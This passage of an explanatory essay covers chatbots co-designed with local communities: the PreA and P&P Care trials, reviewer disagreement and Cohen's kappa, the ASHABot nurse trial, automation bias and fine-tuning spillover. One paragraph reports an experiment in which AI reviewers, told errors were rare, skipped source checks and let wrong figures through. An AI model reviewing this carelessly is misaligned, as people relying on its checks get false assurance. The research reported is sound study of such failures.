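A later randomised trial paired the chatbot with nurses who stepped in when software detected uncertainty. According to the review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, average satisfaction among 2,164 patients was 3.91 with the chatbot and nurses together and 3.39 with nurses alone. The review advises caution, partly because only 20 nurses took part and the analysis apparently didn't allow for differences between them. The software also missed six of 40 answers that were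 uncertain or potentially harmful.

Directing someone to the laboratory is much easier than diagnosing an illness, so this success doesn't outweigh PreA's failure. But it does suggest that the result depends heavily on what developers do with recordings before and alongside training. The PreA experiment shows the risk of copying unreviewed practice, but it didn't test training on reviewed corrections such as FarmerChat's. Tao and colleagues call for comparing co-design with better collections of medical dialogue.

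### What the hospital trial measured

A randomised trial then tested PreA at two hospitals in western China, with 111 specialists from 24 disciplines. The analysis covered 2,069 patients. About a third used PreA by themselves, a third used it with a staff member's help, and a third didn't use it.

Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average for patients who used PreA by themselves and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists rated the referral report's value for coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5 with PreA and 1.73 without. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without. Help from staff made no significant difference to these results.

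This is a strong result for PreA, but it doesn't show how much co-design contributed. Patients in the comparison group had no chatbot, and their specialists received a report that gave only the patient's age and sex. The trial therefore compared a chatbot that writes referrals with having almost no referral. Another competent chatbot might have saved just as much time. To measure the contribution of co-design, the trial would have needed another group of patients using a chatbot designed without local people.

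The time saved for specialists is also a little less than the main figure, because they spent 0.25 minutes reading each PreA report, compared with 0.07 minutes for an ordinary one. Including reading, their time per patient fell by about 24%, from 4.48 to 3.39 minutes. Patients spent more time in total, since they talked to PreA first. Many would have been sitting in the waiting room anyway, so having a better-informed specialist was probably worth the extra time.

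### Basu's critique and the team's case

*Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Basu, 2026), an August 2026 commentary by a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, questions how much the study established. It praises the trial's design and considers the shorter consultations the most robust main result, because the times came from records. The other two main results were ratings by people who could tell whether the patient had used PreA, and specialists would almost inevitably prefer a full report to a note of the patient's age and sex.

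Basu also points out that the trial didn't test whether the diagnoses were correct or count harm to patients. Shortening a consultation that already lasted only four minutes is not obviously an improvement. Supporters of PreA can reply that the specialists' notes showed no detectable change in their decisions, but Basu regards that as weak reassurance. A specialist could occasionally adopt a wrong suggestion without noticeably changing the overall pattern of notes.

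Basu notes that the claim that co-design works better rests on the virtual patients, the least rigorous part of the study, and calls the finding "hypothesis-generating". Basu thinks it counts against "naive fine-tuning on raw local data" but not against other uses of data. Basu still takes the hypothesis seriously because, if it is true, participation would improve performance as well as being fairer to the people affected.

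The research team had planned to train PreA on recordings, until a community health worker warned in a workshop that "our old conversations" would only teach it "our old problems". The virtual-patient experiment supported the warning, and the co-designed version later did well in real hospitals. The team concludes that developers should treat communities as partners in design instead of merely collecting their data.

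The health worker was right about these recordings, and the workshops helped by bringing the problem up early. But one experienced doctor might have given the same advice, and a few hours of testing the trained copy would have shown the missing diagnoses. Basu's verdict fits the evidence better than the team's. Commercial interests are another reason to want an outside replication, since Basu notes that Tencent's WeChat AI provided technical support and that talks about licensing PreA are under way.

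### Should AI copy local practice or improve on it?

Tao and colleagues ask whether a medical model should reflect local practice or help to reform it. The answer depends on the practice. A chatbot should learn the local word for fever and which drugs the clinic stocks. A clinician with twenty people waiting may skip asking about other medicines, but a chatbot shouldn't learn to do so, because it can talk to all twenty at once. Recordings of consultations contain both kinds of practice, and ordinary fine-tuning can't separate them.

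People can't always tell a shortcut from good sense either. Suppose a village doctor sends a patient with mild back pain home without a scan. This could be a shortcut, or good sense if the nearest scanner is a day's journey away. An expert who marks transcripts against a guideline may object in both cases. For PreA, the guideline is a reasonable standard because its patients are already at a hospital that has the equipment. In a village clinic, a chatbot held to the same standard might recommend tests that patients can't get. Local doctors and patients could say which omissions make sense, which is a good reason to involve them in sorting the recordings before training.

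PreA itself copies some local practice. It is limited to eight to ten exchanges because clinics have so little time. The participants accepted short consultations and helped to improve their content. The demand for reform also came partly from inside the system, from a community health worker who objected to the old conversations.

### The companion trial in primary care

An overlapping group of researchers built a second chatbot, P&P Care, which gives health advice to people in places with few doctors. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,113 participants from the same 11 provinces. The trial tested whether it helped to give people short video lessons on how to talk to the chatbot before they used it. Everyone used the same co-designed chatbot, so the trial did not compare it with another kind.

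Experts who read the conversations rated participants' awareness of their own health needs at an average of 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without. When participants rated their own awareness, the two groups hardly differed, at 3.79 and 3.72. The lessons taught people how to hold the conversations that the experts judged, so part of the gain may reflect clearer conversations rather than a better understanding of their health. The results show that these co-designed lessons were useful, but lessons written by a teacher working alone might have done as well.

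Li and colleagues also compared P&P Care with the 110 recorded consultations mentioned above. For diagnosis, experts gave the chatbot with lessons 4.13 and the recorded doctors 2.86. This comparison was not randomised, and the raters could easily recognise which conversations involved a doctor. The doctors' scores are still interesting because they are fairly close to those of the PreA copy trained on similar recordings:

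| | Recorded doctors | PreA after training on recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2.86 | 2.47 |
| Test ordering | 2.68 | 2.21 |

The resemblance is only rough, because the experts scored conversations in one study and referral reports in the other. But it fits the explanation that training lowered PreA's quality towards that of the transcripts.

The development of P&P Care is a more concrete example of what co-design can contribute. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, the team's own account, describes a workshop in which an older woman said she was less afraid of a wrong answer than of not knowing how to begin. The team made a short video about starting a conversation. Later, in a pilot in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, the internet connection was so poor that only four of ten people completed their consultation. Engineers reduced the amount of data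 the chatbot needed and made some functions work offline. The completion rate then reached 98.43% in a simulation of very bad connections.

Any field test would probably have revealed the connection problem. The woman's remark is better evidence for co-design, because a usage log would have recorded only that she typed nothing.

### Studies that compare participation with none

There is a direct comparison for a model's general principles, but not for local knowledge. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a training method in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. They asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on them. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable entries.

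The researchers wanted principles that appealed to people with different views. They used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups, estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, and multiplied the two shares. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723.

They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the principles that the AI company Anthropic used for its Claude models. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is a much better test of participation than the PreA experiment, because the main difference between the models was where their principles came from.

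The study also has limits. Seven of the 21 example statements that participants saw at the start drew on Anthropic's principles, and the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. They also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. Above all, choosing principles is a different task from supplying facts. A national vote can show whether people want a chatbot to be impartial, but not which tests a clinic in Gansu can run.

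Evidence on co-design from other health programmes is thin. Sandborg, Reese and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Interventions Targeting Parents to Improve Early Childhood Movement, Nutrition, and Sleep*, reviewed 38 digital programmes for parents of young children. Studies of 24 of these programmes reported co-design or engagement, but only six examined whether engagement made a programme more effective, and their findings were mixed. Engagement here includes how much parents used an app, so those six don't isolate the effect of involving parents in the design.

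*The effects of co-designed physical activity interventions in older adults* could combine only two studies, with 433 participants, for its main estimate. The estimated effect of co-designed programmes was an increase in activity of 0.28 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.69. That range includes a slight loss, no effect and a worthwhile gain, so the studies were too small to show whether the programmes increased activity.

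Reviews in related fields describe the same gap. *Co-Design Practices in Diet and Nutrition Research* found no study that tested the effect of participation itself. Of the 14 studies that measured outcomes, 13 reported a significant benefit, perhaps partly because successful studies are more likely to be published. *Co-production practice and future research priorities in United Kingdom-funded applied health research* reports calls for randomised evaluations that separate the effect of involving people from the effect of what they help make.

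For chatbots, such an evaluation would need several development teams, because a difference between two teams could mean only that one had better engineers. Each team would get the same model, budget and deadline, and half of them, chosen at random, would work with local people. Clinicians and patients who had no part in the design would judge the results. The teams without local partners should be free to spend the money they save on more testing, since real developers face that choice.

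## What happens when reviewers disagree or make mistakes?

Local people who help design a system or check its answers sometimes disagree. When two advisers judge the same answer differently, one may be wrong, or they may have pictured different patients, worked in different districts or wanted different things from the answer. A team should find out why they disagree before settling the matter, because a vote that removes mistakes can also remove good advice for a minority.

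### Four causes and their remedies

| Cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An officer approves an insecticide dose ten times too strong | Check the label and correct the answer |
| Missing context | A health worker asks for a dose without saying whether the patient is a mother or a newborn | Ask the user, then answer |
| Practices that rightly differ by place | Upland and lowland farmers sow rice in different weeks | Store an answer for each kind of land |
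| Different values | One farmer wants the highest yield and another wants to avoid chemicals | Offer both options with their drawbacks |

Two nurses could answer the question about a dose differently and both be right. The question comes from a trial of ASHABot, a chatbot for health workers (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, *ASHABot*, 2024).

Adding facts often reveals why advisers disagree. If they agree once they know who the patient is or where the field lies, the question was incomplete or the right practice depends on the place. If they still disagree, a product label, a regulation or a field trial may show that one of them is wrong. If they accept the same facts but still give different advice, they probably differ in values, such as how much risk to take. The CataractBot doctors who disagreed about whether patients should wait ten days or two weeks before a head bath may have differed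 only in how cautious they were.

Reviewers also differ in how good an answer has to be before they accept it. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* reports how clinicians rated AI-drafted letters explaining treatment recommendations to cancer patients. Their willingness to recommend the drafting tool to colleagues varied widely, and the study suggests that some clinicians had stricter standards. However, too few clinicians rated each letter to tell whether low ratings came from strict clinicians or bad letters.

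### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The percentage of answers on which two advisers agree can be misleading. If both accept nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the advisers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts an answer. The weighted kappa used for the Community Scorers is a version for ratings on a scale.

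Suppose two advisers judge the same 100 answers:

| | Second adviser accepts | Second adviser rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First adviser accepts | 70 | 10 |
| First adviser rejects | 10 | 10 |

The two reviewers agree on 80 of 100 answers, so their observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.80. Each accepts 80% of the answers. By chance, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so their expected agreement, $p_e$, is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

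Kappa is much lower than 80% because the advisers would agree on 68 answers by chance alone. They agreed on only 12 more than that, out of a possible 32. Each adviser rejected 20 answers, and the other adviser accepted half of them. This is a concern for a service that relies on advisers to stop bad answers.

Kappa also depends on how common bad answers are. If the advisers had both accepted 40 answers, both rejected 40 and disagreed on the other 20, each rejecting 10, they would still agree on 80%, but kappa would be 0.6. If two advisers each reject just one of 100 answers, and not the same one, they agree on 98%, but kappa is slightly below zero. So a team should publish the full table of verdicts along with kappa, especially when most of its answers are good.

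Kappa measures whether reviewers agree, not whether they are right. Two nurses who learned from the same outdated handbook could score a perfect 1 and both be wrong. An upland and a lowland agronomist could score close to zero without either making a mistake. Kappa also requires both reviewers to judge the same answers. Before ASHABot's launch, one doctor rated the accuracy of 63 answers at about 94% and another rated 100 answers at 85%. The gap could come from differences in the answers or in how the doctors judged them.

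### Votes, senior reviewers and several right answers

A majority vote works well when advisers make mistakes independently. Suppose a question has one right answer and each adviser independently has a 70% chance of giving it. The majority of a panel of five is then right about 84% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 25 about 98%.

Suppose 100 farmers review a chatbot's advice on when to sow rice. Seventy farm in the lowlands and 30 in the uplands, where the right date is different. Each farmer correctly votes for the date that works on their own land. The lowland date wins by 70 to 30, and if the chatbot then gives it to everyone, every upland farmer gets the wrong advice.

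Recruiting more reviewers makes this worse. In a large district with the same mix of farmers, a random panel of five has a lowland majority about 84% of the time, and a panel of 25 about 98%. The arithmetic is the same as for the advisers, but here it makes bad advice for the uplands more certain. This is how the 100 farmers fare under different rules:

| Rule | Lowland farmers advised correctly | Upland farmers advised correctly | Total |
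|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70 |
| Decision by a senior agronomist who knows only the lowlands | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70 |
| An answer drawn at random, in proportion to the votes | 49 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 58 |
| Both dates, labelled by type of land | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100 |
| A question about the land, then one date | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100 |

The last two rows assume that farmers know which kind of land they have. Fewer farmers get the right date under the random draw than under the vote, and most upland farmers still get the wrong one, even though the draw sounds fair to the minority.

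A senior adjudicator is most useful when the dispute is about a fact that they have good reason to know. FarmerChat sends its reviewers' larger disagreements to a senior agronomist. An adjudicator's preference could become the official answer, so adjudicators should have to write down their reasons. Readers can then see whether a decision rests on a fact that settles the dispute, such as "The label says 0.5 ml", or on a preference, such as "I would wait longer".

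When reviewers disagree about values, it makes sense to keep several accepted answers, as FarmerChat does for organic and chemical treatments. Keeping several answers is a bad way to handle disagreement about a product's dose, because one of the doses may be dangerous and the farmer can't tell which.

Making the answer depend on place is clearly best for the rice farmers, but it divides the reviewers into smaller groups. If the 30 upland farmers grow ten different crops, perhaps three can judge the advice on each, so one reviewer's mistake matters a great deal. I would add a condition only when someone can explain why the place changes the answer, for instance because upland fields depend on the first rains.

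### Training a model on the spread of opinion

Developers can also keep the votes and train a model on them. Suppose a model estimates the probability *p* that a reviewer will accept an answer which 70% of reviewers accepted. If the training data contain only the majority's verdict, "accept", training pushes *p* towards 1 and the dissent disappears. If they contain the actual split, the loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

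which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. Such a model can warn that reviewers would probably divide over an answer, and the chatbot can then ask the user for more detail.

Keeping every vote is not enough when developers train the chatbot itself. Take direct preference optimisation, the method of training on choices between two answers. If 70 of the farmers' choices favour the lowland date and 30 the upland date, and the question doesn't mention the land, the loss is lowest when

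$$\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.7, \quad\text{so}\quad \Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}$$

Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards the lowland date, as the logarithm of the change in the odds. With β at 0.1, Δ is about 8.5, which multiplies the odds by nearly 4,800. A model that was equally likely to give either date before training would end up giving the upland date about once in 4,800 replies. Real training usually stops well before this point, but it moves the model in the same direction. The result is close to a majority vote, even though all 30 upland choices are in the data. Adding the type of land to each question solves the problem, because the model can then learn a different preference for each type.

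Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider an earlier decision, which is whose opinions to collect. Human feedback is expensive, so developers often have an AI model guess what each person would prefer and ask people about only some of the comparisons. The guesses are worse for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues give each person *i* a score, $U_i$, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for that person's choices. A comparison on which the person has actually been asked has no error. They then choose which comparisons to ask about so as to maximise

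$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

The weight $w_i$ can favour a chosen group, and ε is a small constant. When ρ is 1 and the weights are equal, the formula maximises the average score. Lower values of ρ favour people whom the labels represent badly. The main experiments set ρ to −5 and ε to 0.5, so a small improvement for someone who scores 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone who scores 0.9.

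Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the average can leave a group badly represented even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's minimum. In their experiments, obtaining true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between a model trained only on AI guesses and one trained only on true labels.

The training experiments used invented profiles with synthetic preferences, however, so real minorities may be harder to serve. The method also relies on three other AI models to estimate where the guesses are wrong. If all three lack information about upland farming, they may agree on a bad guess and fail to flag that an upland farmer should be consulted.

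### ASHABot's votes among nurses

ASHABot answers questions in Hindi on WhatsApp for ASHAs, women who visit homes in Indian villages to advise on pregnancy, vaccination and childcare. ASHAs receive three or four weeks of initial training. The non-profit Khushi Baby built ASHABot with Microsoft Research, using the same open-source software as CataractBot.

CataractBot's experts are doctors, but ASHABot's are auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise the health workers and have 18 months of training. ASHABot's designers thought it safer to combine several nurses' opinions than to rely on one. To save the nurses' time, the designers consulted them only when the knowledge base had no answer.

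When a chatbot can't answer a health worker's question, it first replies "I don't know" and sends the question to several nurses. GPT-4 picks out the relevant parts of their replies and, if they conflict, chooses the most common answer. If there is a tie or fewer than three nurses give a relevant reply, the chatbot asks more nurses. It then sends the agreed answer to the health worker, and doctors decide whether to add it to the knowledge base.

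Twenty health workers and 15 nurses took part in a 107-day trial of ASHABot in Salumbar, Rajasthan, in 2024. The health workers sent 1,612 clinical questions, and ASHABot couldn't answer 264 of them. The nurses reached a consensus on 19 of these, or 7%. The agreed answers took an average of 58.6 hours to arrive, which was usually too late to be useful.

These figures are weak evidence of how well nurses vote, because questions seldom received enough replies to count votes; the average was 2.28. Nurses received no payment or other incentive, and some found the questions too basic. One feared that colleagues would judge her if she admitted not knowing something simple. Most nurses ignored questions they couldn't answer instead of replying "I don't know", so silence could mean that a nurse was busy, was confused or didn't know the answer.

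Nurses sometimes didn't answer because they lacked context. One declined to say how much walking is safe in pregnancy, because a woman with a high-risk pregnancy may need bed rest. Another ignored a question about the BCG vaccine because the software had transcribed it as "BCC". The nurses had no way to ask the health worker what she meant. A button to request more information would probably have helped more than a better voting rule.

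The votes weren't fully independent either. Two nurses who were neighbours discussed questions and answered them on each other's phones. This helped them learn, and one found out what folic acid does, but any mistake they shared would count as two votes.

The health workers liked ASHABot. They could ask it things they were too embarrassed to ask a supervisor, and in 95.7% of their replies to a short poll, they said the answer was helpful. They generally said they would trust the chatbot over a nurse if the two disagreed. The exception was the most active user, who believed that iron tablets should be taken at night after food, while ASHABot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse, who agreed with her, and they kept to that view.

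Ramjee and colleagues count this as a human error, but I think the case is less clear. The body absorbs iron better on an empty stomach, but health workers often suggest taking it with food if it makes a woman feel sick. The nurse may have turned advice that is sound for some women into a rule for all of them. A vote among nurses with the same habit would have confirmed the rule, whereas a doctor could have added that it applies only to women who feel sick.

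ASHABot has since grown. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers*, from June 2025, reports that 869 health workers had joined and that the system had carried more than 24,000 messages, all in the Udaipur district. That averages about 28 messages per health worker, compared with 88 in the trial, and some had used it only once or twice. Microsoft says the nurses' combined answers now arrive "within hours", but gives no figures for how often the nurses reach a consensus. In December 2026, the front page of Khushi Baby's website listed three other AI projects and didn't mention ASHABot, so its current size is unclear.

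### Reviewers who accept a wrong draft

ASHABot's nurses had to write their own answers. Advisers who start from an AI draft can make a different mistake, accepting the draft because it reads well. Researchers call this *automation bias*.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got suggestions without errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

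Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the bad advice. The trial is strong evidence that training alone doesn't protect doctors, though it doesn't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

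Those trials measured the harm done by bad advice, while *EduPanel* (2026) measured how often reviewers notice it. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They rarely revised their own ratings, even when they had noticed something wrong with the AI's.

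Suppose advisers with the same rates check 100 farming answers, ten of which are wrong. One adviser would catch four or five of the wrong answers and object to nine good ones. Two advisers working independently would together catch about seven wrong answers but object to about 17 good ones. A second opinion is therefore useful for dangerous subjects such as pesticides, but for other subjects it adds too many mistaken objections for the few extra errors it catches.

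Reviewers can still remove most errors when the drafts are bad enough to attract attention, because a garbled sentence is easier to notice than a fluent one with the wrong dose. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, cites a study in which human reviewers cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that a lawyer can look up a citation that appears in an AI's legal draft, but nothing in the draft points to a court ruling the AI missed, so the lawyer has to repeat the research to find it. Advice to a farmer may similarly leave out the instruction to keep a chemical away from the well. People leave things out too. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found 117 errors in 800 routine emergency radiology reports, and omissions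 were the most common kind.

Daily work is probably harder on reviewers than these experiments. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, while the Sankara eye doctors spent about 28 seconds on a draft. Half of the suggestions in the Pakistani trial's flawed group were wrong, but errors are rare in a good service, and people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Fatigue probably adds to the problem late in a shift, though none of these results isolates its effect.

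Reviewers' expectations also affect how carefully they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers, apparently AI models, reviewed business briefs. When told that 3% of drafts had errors, though the true rate was 30%, they checked no sources in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, they always checked sources and no wrong figure got through. People may behave differently, but a manager who praises a chatbot's accuracy should expect advisers to check it less.

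Careful reviewers can be wrong if their training is out of date. An agronomist who last studied the rules before India banned paraquat could read every word of a draft that recommends it and still approve it. Showing the current rule and its date next to the draft would fix this. Deference to seniors is harder to fix. One health worker in the ASHABot study challenged a nurse who had given a deworming tablet to a woman three months pregnant. The tablet is normally given in the sixth month. The nurse said nothing would happen. The health worker reported it to a doctor, but many juniors would not have pursued it.

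### Checks that catch more mistakes

Asking reviewers to form their own judgment before they see the draft is probably the best way to keep a persuasive draft from swaying them. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) lists this kind of deliberate friction among the known remedies for over-reliance, citing a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. One design in that experiment had people make their own decision before seeing the AI's. Such designs reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less.

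The Sankara doctors needed 52 seconds to write an answer, so writing one before every review would cancel the benefit of having a draft. Doing it for one answer in 20 would add less than three seconds to the average review. For the rest, an adviser could list only the essentials, such as the product, the dose and the main safety warning, and then look for them in the draft. The list also helps the adviser notice omissions.

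A warning next to a doubtful AI suggestion can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors, all trained in AI, worked on six cases with ChatGPT suggestions, three of which were wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on three other AI models' opinions. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

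That gain is worthwhile, but the trial can't show which part of the display produced it. The traffic light also depends on the other models having information that ChatGPT lacks. They may catch an error that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's advice but miss a mistake about a local pesticide rule because they lack the same information. This kind of check can still help even when it raises false alarms. In the radiology study, only 56.5% of the AI's alerts about routine reports were right, but checking with the AI was still faster than proofreading without it.

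Teams can use control items to check whether a reviewer is still paying attention. FarmerChat does this by repeating answers that the same person has judged before. A team can also mix in answers that contain a known error and count how many the reviewer misses. Ten of these are too few to judge anyone by, because a reviewer who catches five of the ten errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The team must also make sure that no planted error can reach a user.

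To limit deference, reviewers should give their verdicts separately, before they learn what a senior colleague thinks. ASHABot's nurses asked to see one another's answers, which would help them learn. The software could show each nurse the others' answers once she has sent her own.

Teams that check every answer, as PROMPTS did in Hausa, also need a rule for when they can safely stop. *Counting the Bandages* suggests requiring about 3/*q* correct answers in a row, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate. If the true rate were *q*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* answers would be $(1-q)^n$, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*q*. If the highest acceptable rate is 1%, that means 300 answers.

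But this assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 44%, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, the team needs about 680 answers without a detected error to be equally sure.

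## How can a correction that is right in one place cause errors elsewhere?

Even when reviewers approve a correction that is entirely right, training on it may make the model's answers worse elsewhere. *Spillover* is a change in answers to questions that a correction was not about. Some spillover is useful. If a reviewer corrects the dose of urea in one answer, the developer wants the model to give the new dose when other farmers ask the same thing in different words. But spillover can cause errors when the model also gives that dose where the soil, law or custom is different.

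### How one training step affects other questions

Suppose a developer trains a model on one correction, which consists of a question *x* and an approved answer *y*. Training changes the weights θ slightly so that *y* becomes more likely:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to *y*, and the learning rate η sets the step size. The gradient ∇ contains one number for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the log-probability of *y* would rise if that weight increased.

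Now take another question, *x′*, and a possible answer to it, *y′*. If the step is small, its effect on this answer is roughly the answer's own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

$$\log p_{\theta'}(y'\mid x')-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx \eta\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If both answers depend on the same weights in the same way, the sum is positive and *y′* becomes more likely too. If they depend on different weights, the sum is close to zero and the likelihood of *y′* barely changes. If the sum is negative, *y′* becomes less likely.

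Correcting a model on one example can also change its answers to similar examples. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, demonstrates this with a small model that reads handwritten digits. After one large training step on a "4", the model became more likely to read a "9" as a 4, because the two look alike. Its answers for a "0" hardly changed. The effect is also larger when the model's current answer is further from the one it is learning. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, by Ren and Sutherland, extends the analysis to language models.

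The formula covers only one small step, and the gradients change during training. But in the digit experiments, the ranking of which digits affected which stayed fairly stable for most of training. If language models behave similarly, the questions whose answers a correction disturbs first are also the ones to check later.

### Rice pests in Bihar and western Kenya

FarmerChat's reviewers found that some farming principles, such as the ratios of nutrients a crop needs, hold across countries. But according to Singh and colleagues, advice on rice pests differs substantially between Bihar and western Kenya because the two places have different pests and regulations.

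Suppose farmers should use product A in Bihar and product B in western Kenya. A toy model chooses between them by adding two weights, one for rice pests in general and one for the place. It starts with a 20% chance of recommending A in each place. The developer then trains it on a correction from Bihar.

For this model, each gradient is 1 minus the current probability, or 0.8, on every weight the question uses. The two questions share only the weight for rice pests, so the product of their gradients is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With η at 0.5, the log-probability of A in Kenya rises by 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32, which raises the probability from 20% to about 28%. The formula is an approximation, and the exact calculation gives 27%.

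| Training | Chance of A in Bihar | Chance of A in western Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One step on the Bihar correction | 36% | 27% |
| Repeated steps, until Bihar reaches 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Repeated steps, but the training question names no place | 90% | 90% |

The last row shows a mistake that is likely in practice. A farmer in Bihar has little reason to write "Bihar" in a question, so the developer has to add the place before training. Adding it helps, but in this model Kenyan farmers still get the wrong product 60% of the time. Including Kenyan examples in the same training run would let the model learn how the right answer depends on the place.

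*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that, for one small training step, the influence between two examples is symmetric. If training on Bihar's answer makes Kenya's right answer less likely, training on Kenya's answer from the same starting point makes Bihar's right answer less likely by the same factor. Two teams that take turns correcting one model could therefore undo part of each other's work.

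A real model has billions of weights and may separate the two places much better than this one does. Singh and colleagues can't show how well FarmerChat's model separates them, because their training and test questions all came from Bihar. The project also has a set of reviewed answers from Kenya, so the project team could test the model on the Kenyan questions before and after the Bihar training with little extra work.

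### Training on one country's answers

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) measures this directly for opinions. The researchers asked models how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The models answered as 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States, each with a sex, age group and level of education. The researchers then compared the distribution of answers with real survey responses from the same groups, using a distance that is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the worst match.

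They then used LoRA to fine-tune Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion weights, on the five personas it matched worst, all of which were American. The 1,180 training examples came from survey questions on other subjects, such as politics and the family, and the training took under 15 minutes.

| Personas | Average change in distance | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Americans used in training | −16.8% | 5 | 0 |
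| 12 other Americans | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |
| 23 Slovaks | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| 23 Chinese | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |

Training pushed the model's answers up the scale. This made them more accurate for Slovaks, whose real average of 6.4 is close to the Americans' 6.7, but less accurate for Chinese respondents, who average 2.8. Across the 58 personas left out of training, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out and the average change was not statistically significant, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the losses.

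On average, the damage was smaller than the 50% figure suggests. The Chinese personas started with the smallest distance, 0.173, and ended at about 0.25, no worse than Bielik's original match with Americans. The harm was concentrated among older people. For Chinese men aged 65 and over with little education, the distance reached 0.439, compared with 0.365 for the worst-matched American persona before training.

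The model may simply have picked up a habit of choosing higher numbers, rather than learning anything about American culture. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, on Chinese answers, and its answers about God seem to have moved up too, away from those of the Chinese respondents. The training was supposed to improve its match with five personas, but the match got worse for four of them. Training on the same questions with shuffled answers would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the spillover was real, although the evidence comes from one survey question and two fairly small models.

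Putting several cultures into one model doesn't always cause interference. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks such as spotting hate speech and spam in five languages. In four of the languages, training on ordinary survey answers pooled from five cultures gave lower average scores than training on answers from one culture. In Turkish, the score fell from 52.6 to 44.5. With an enlarged version of the survey data, pooling raised the score in three of the five languages. More varied examples may have helped the model tell the cultures apart.

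### Forgetting

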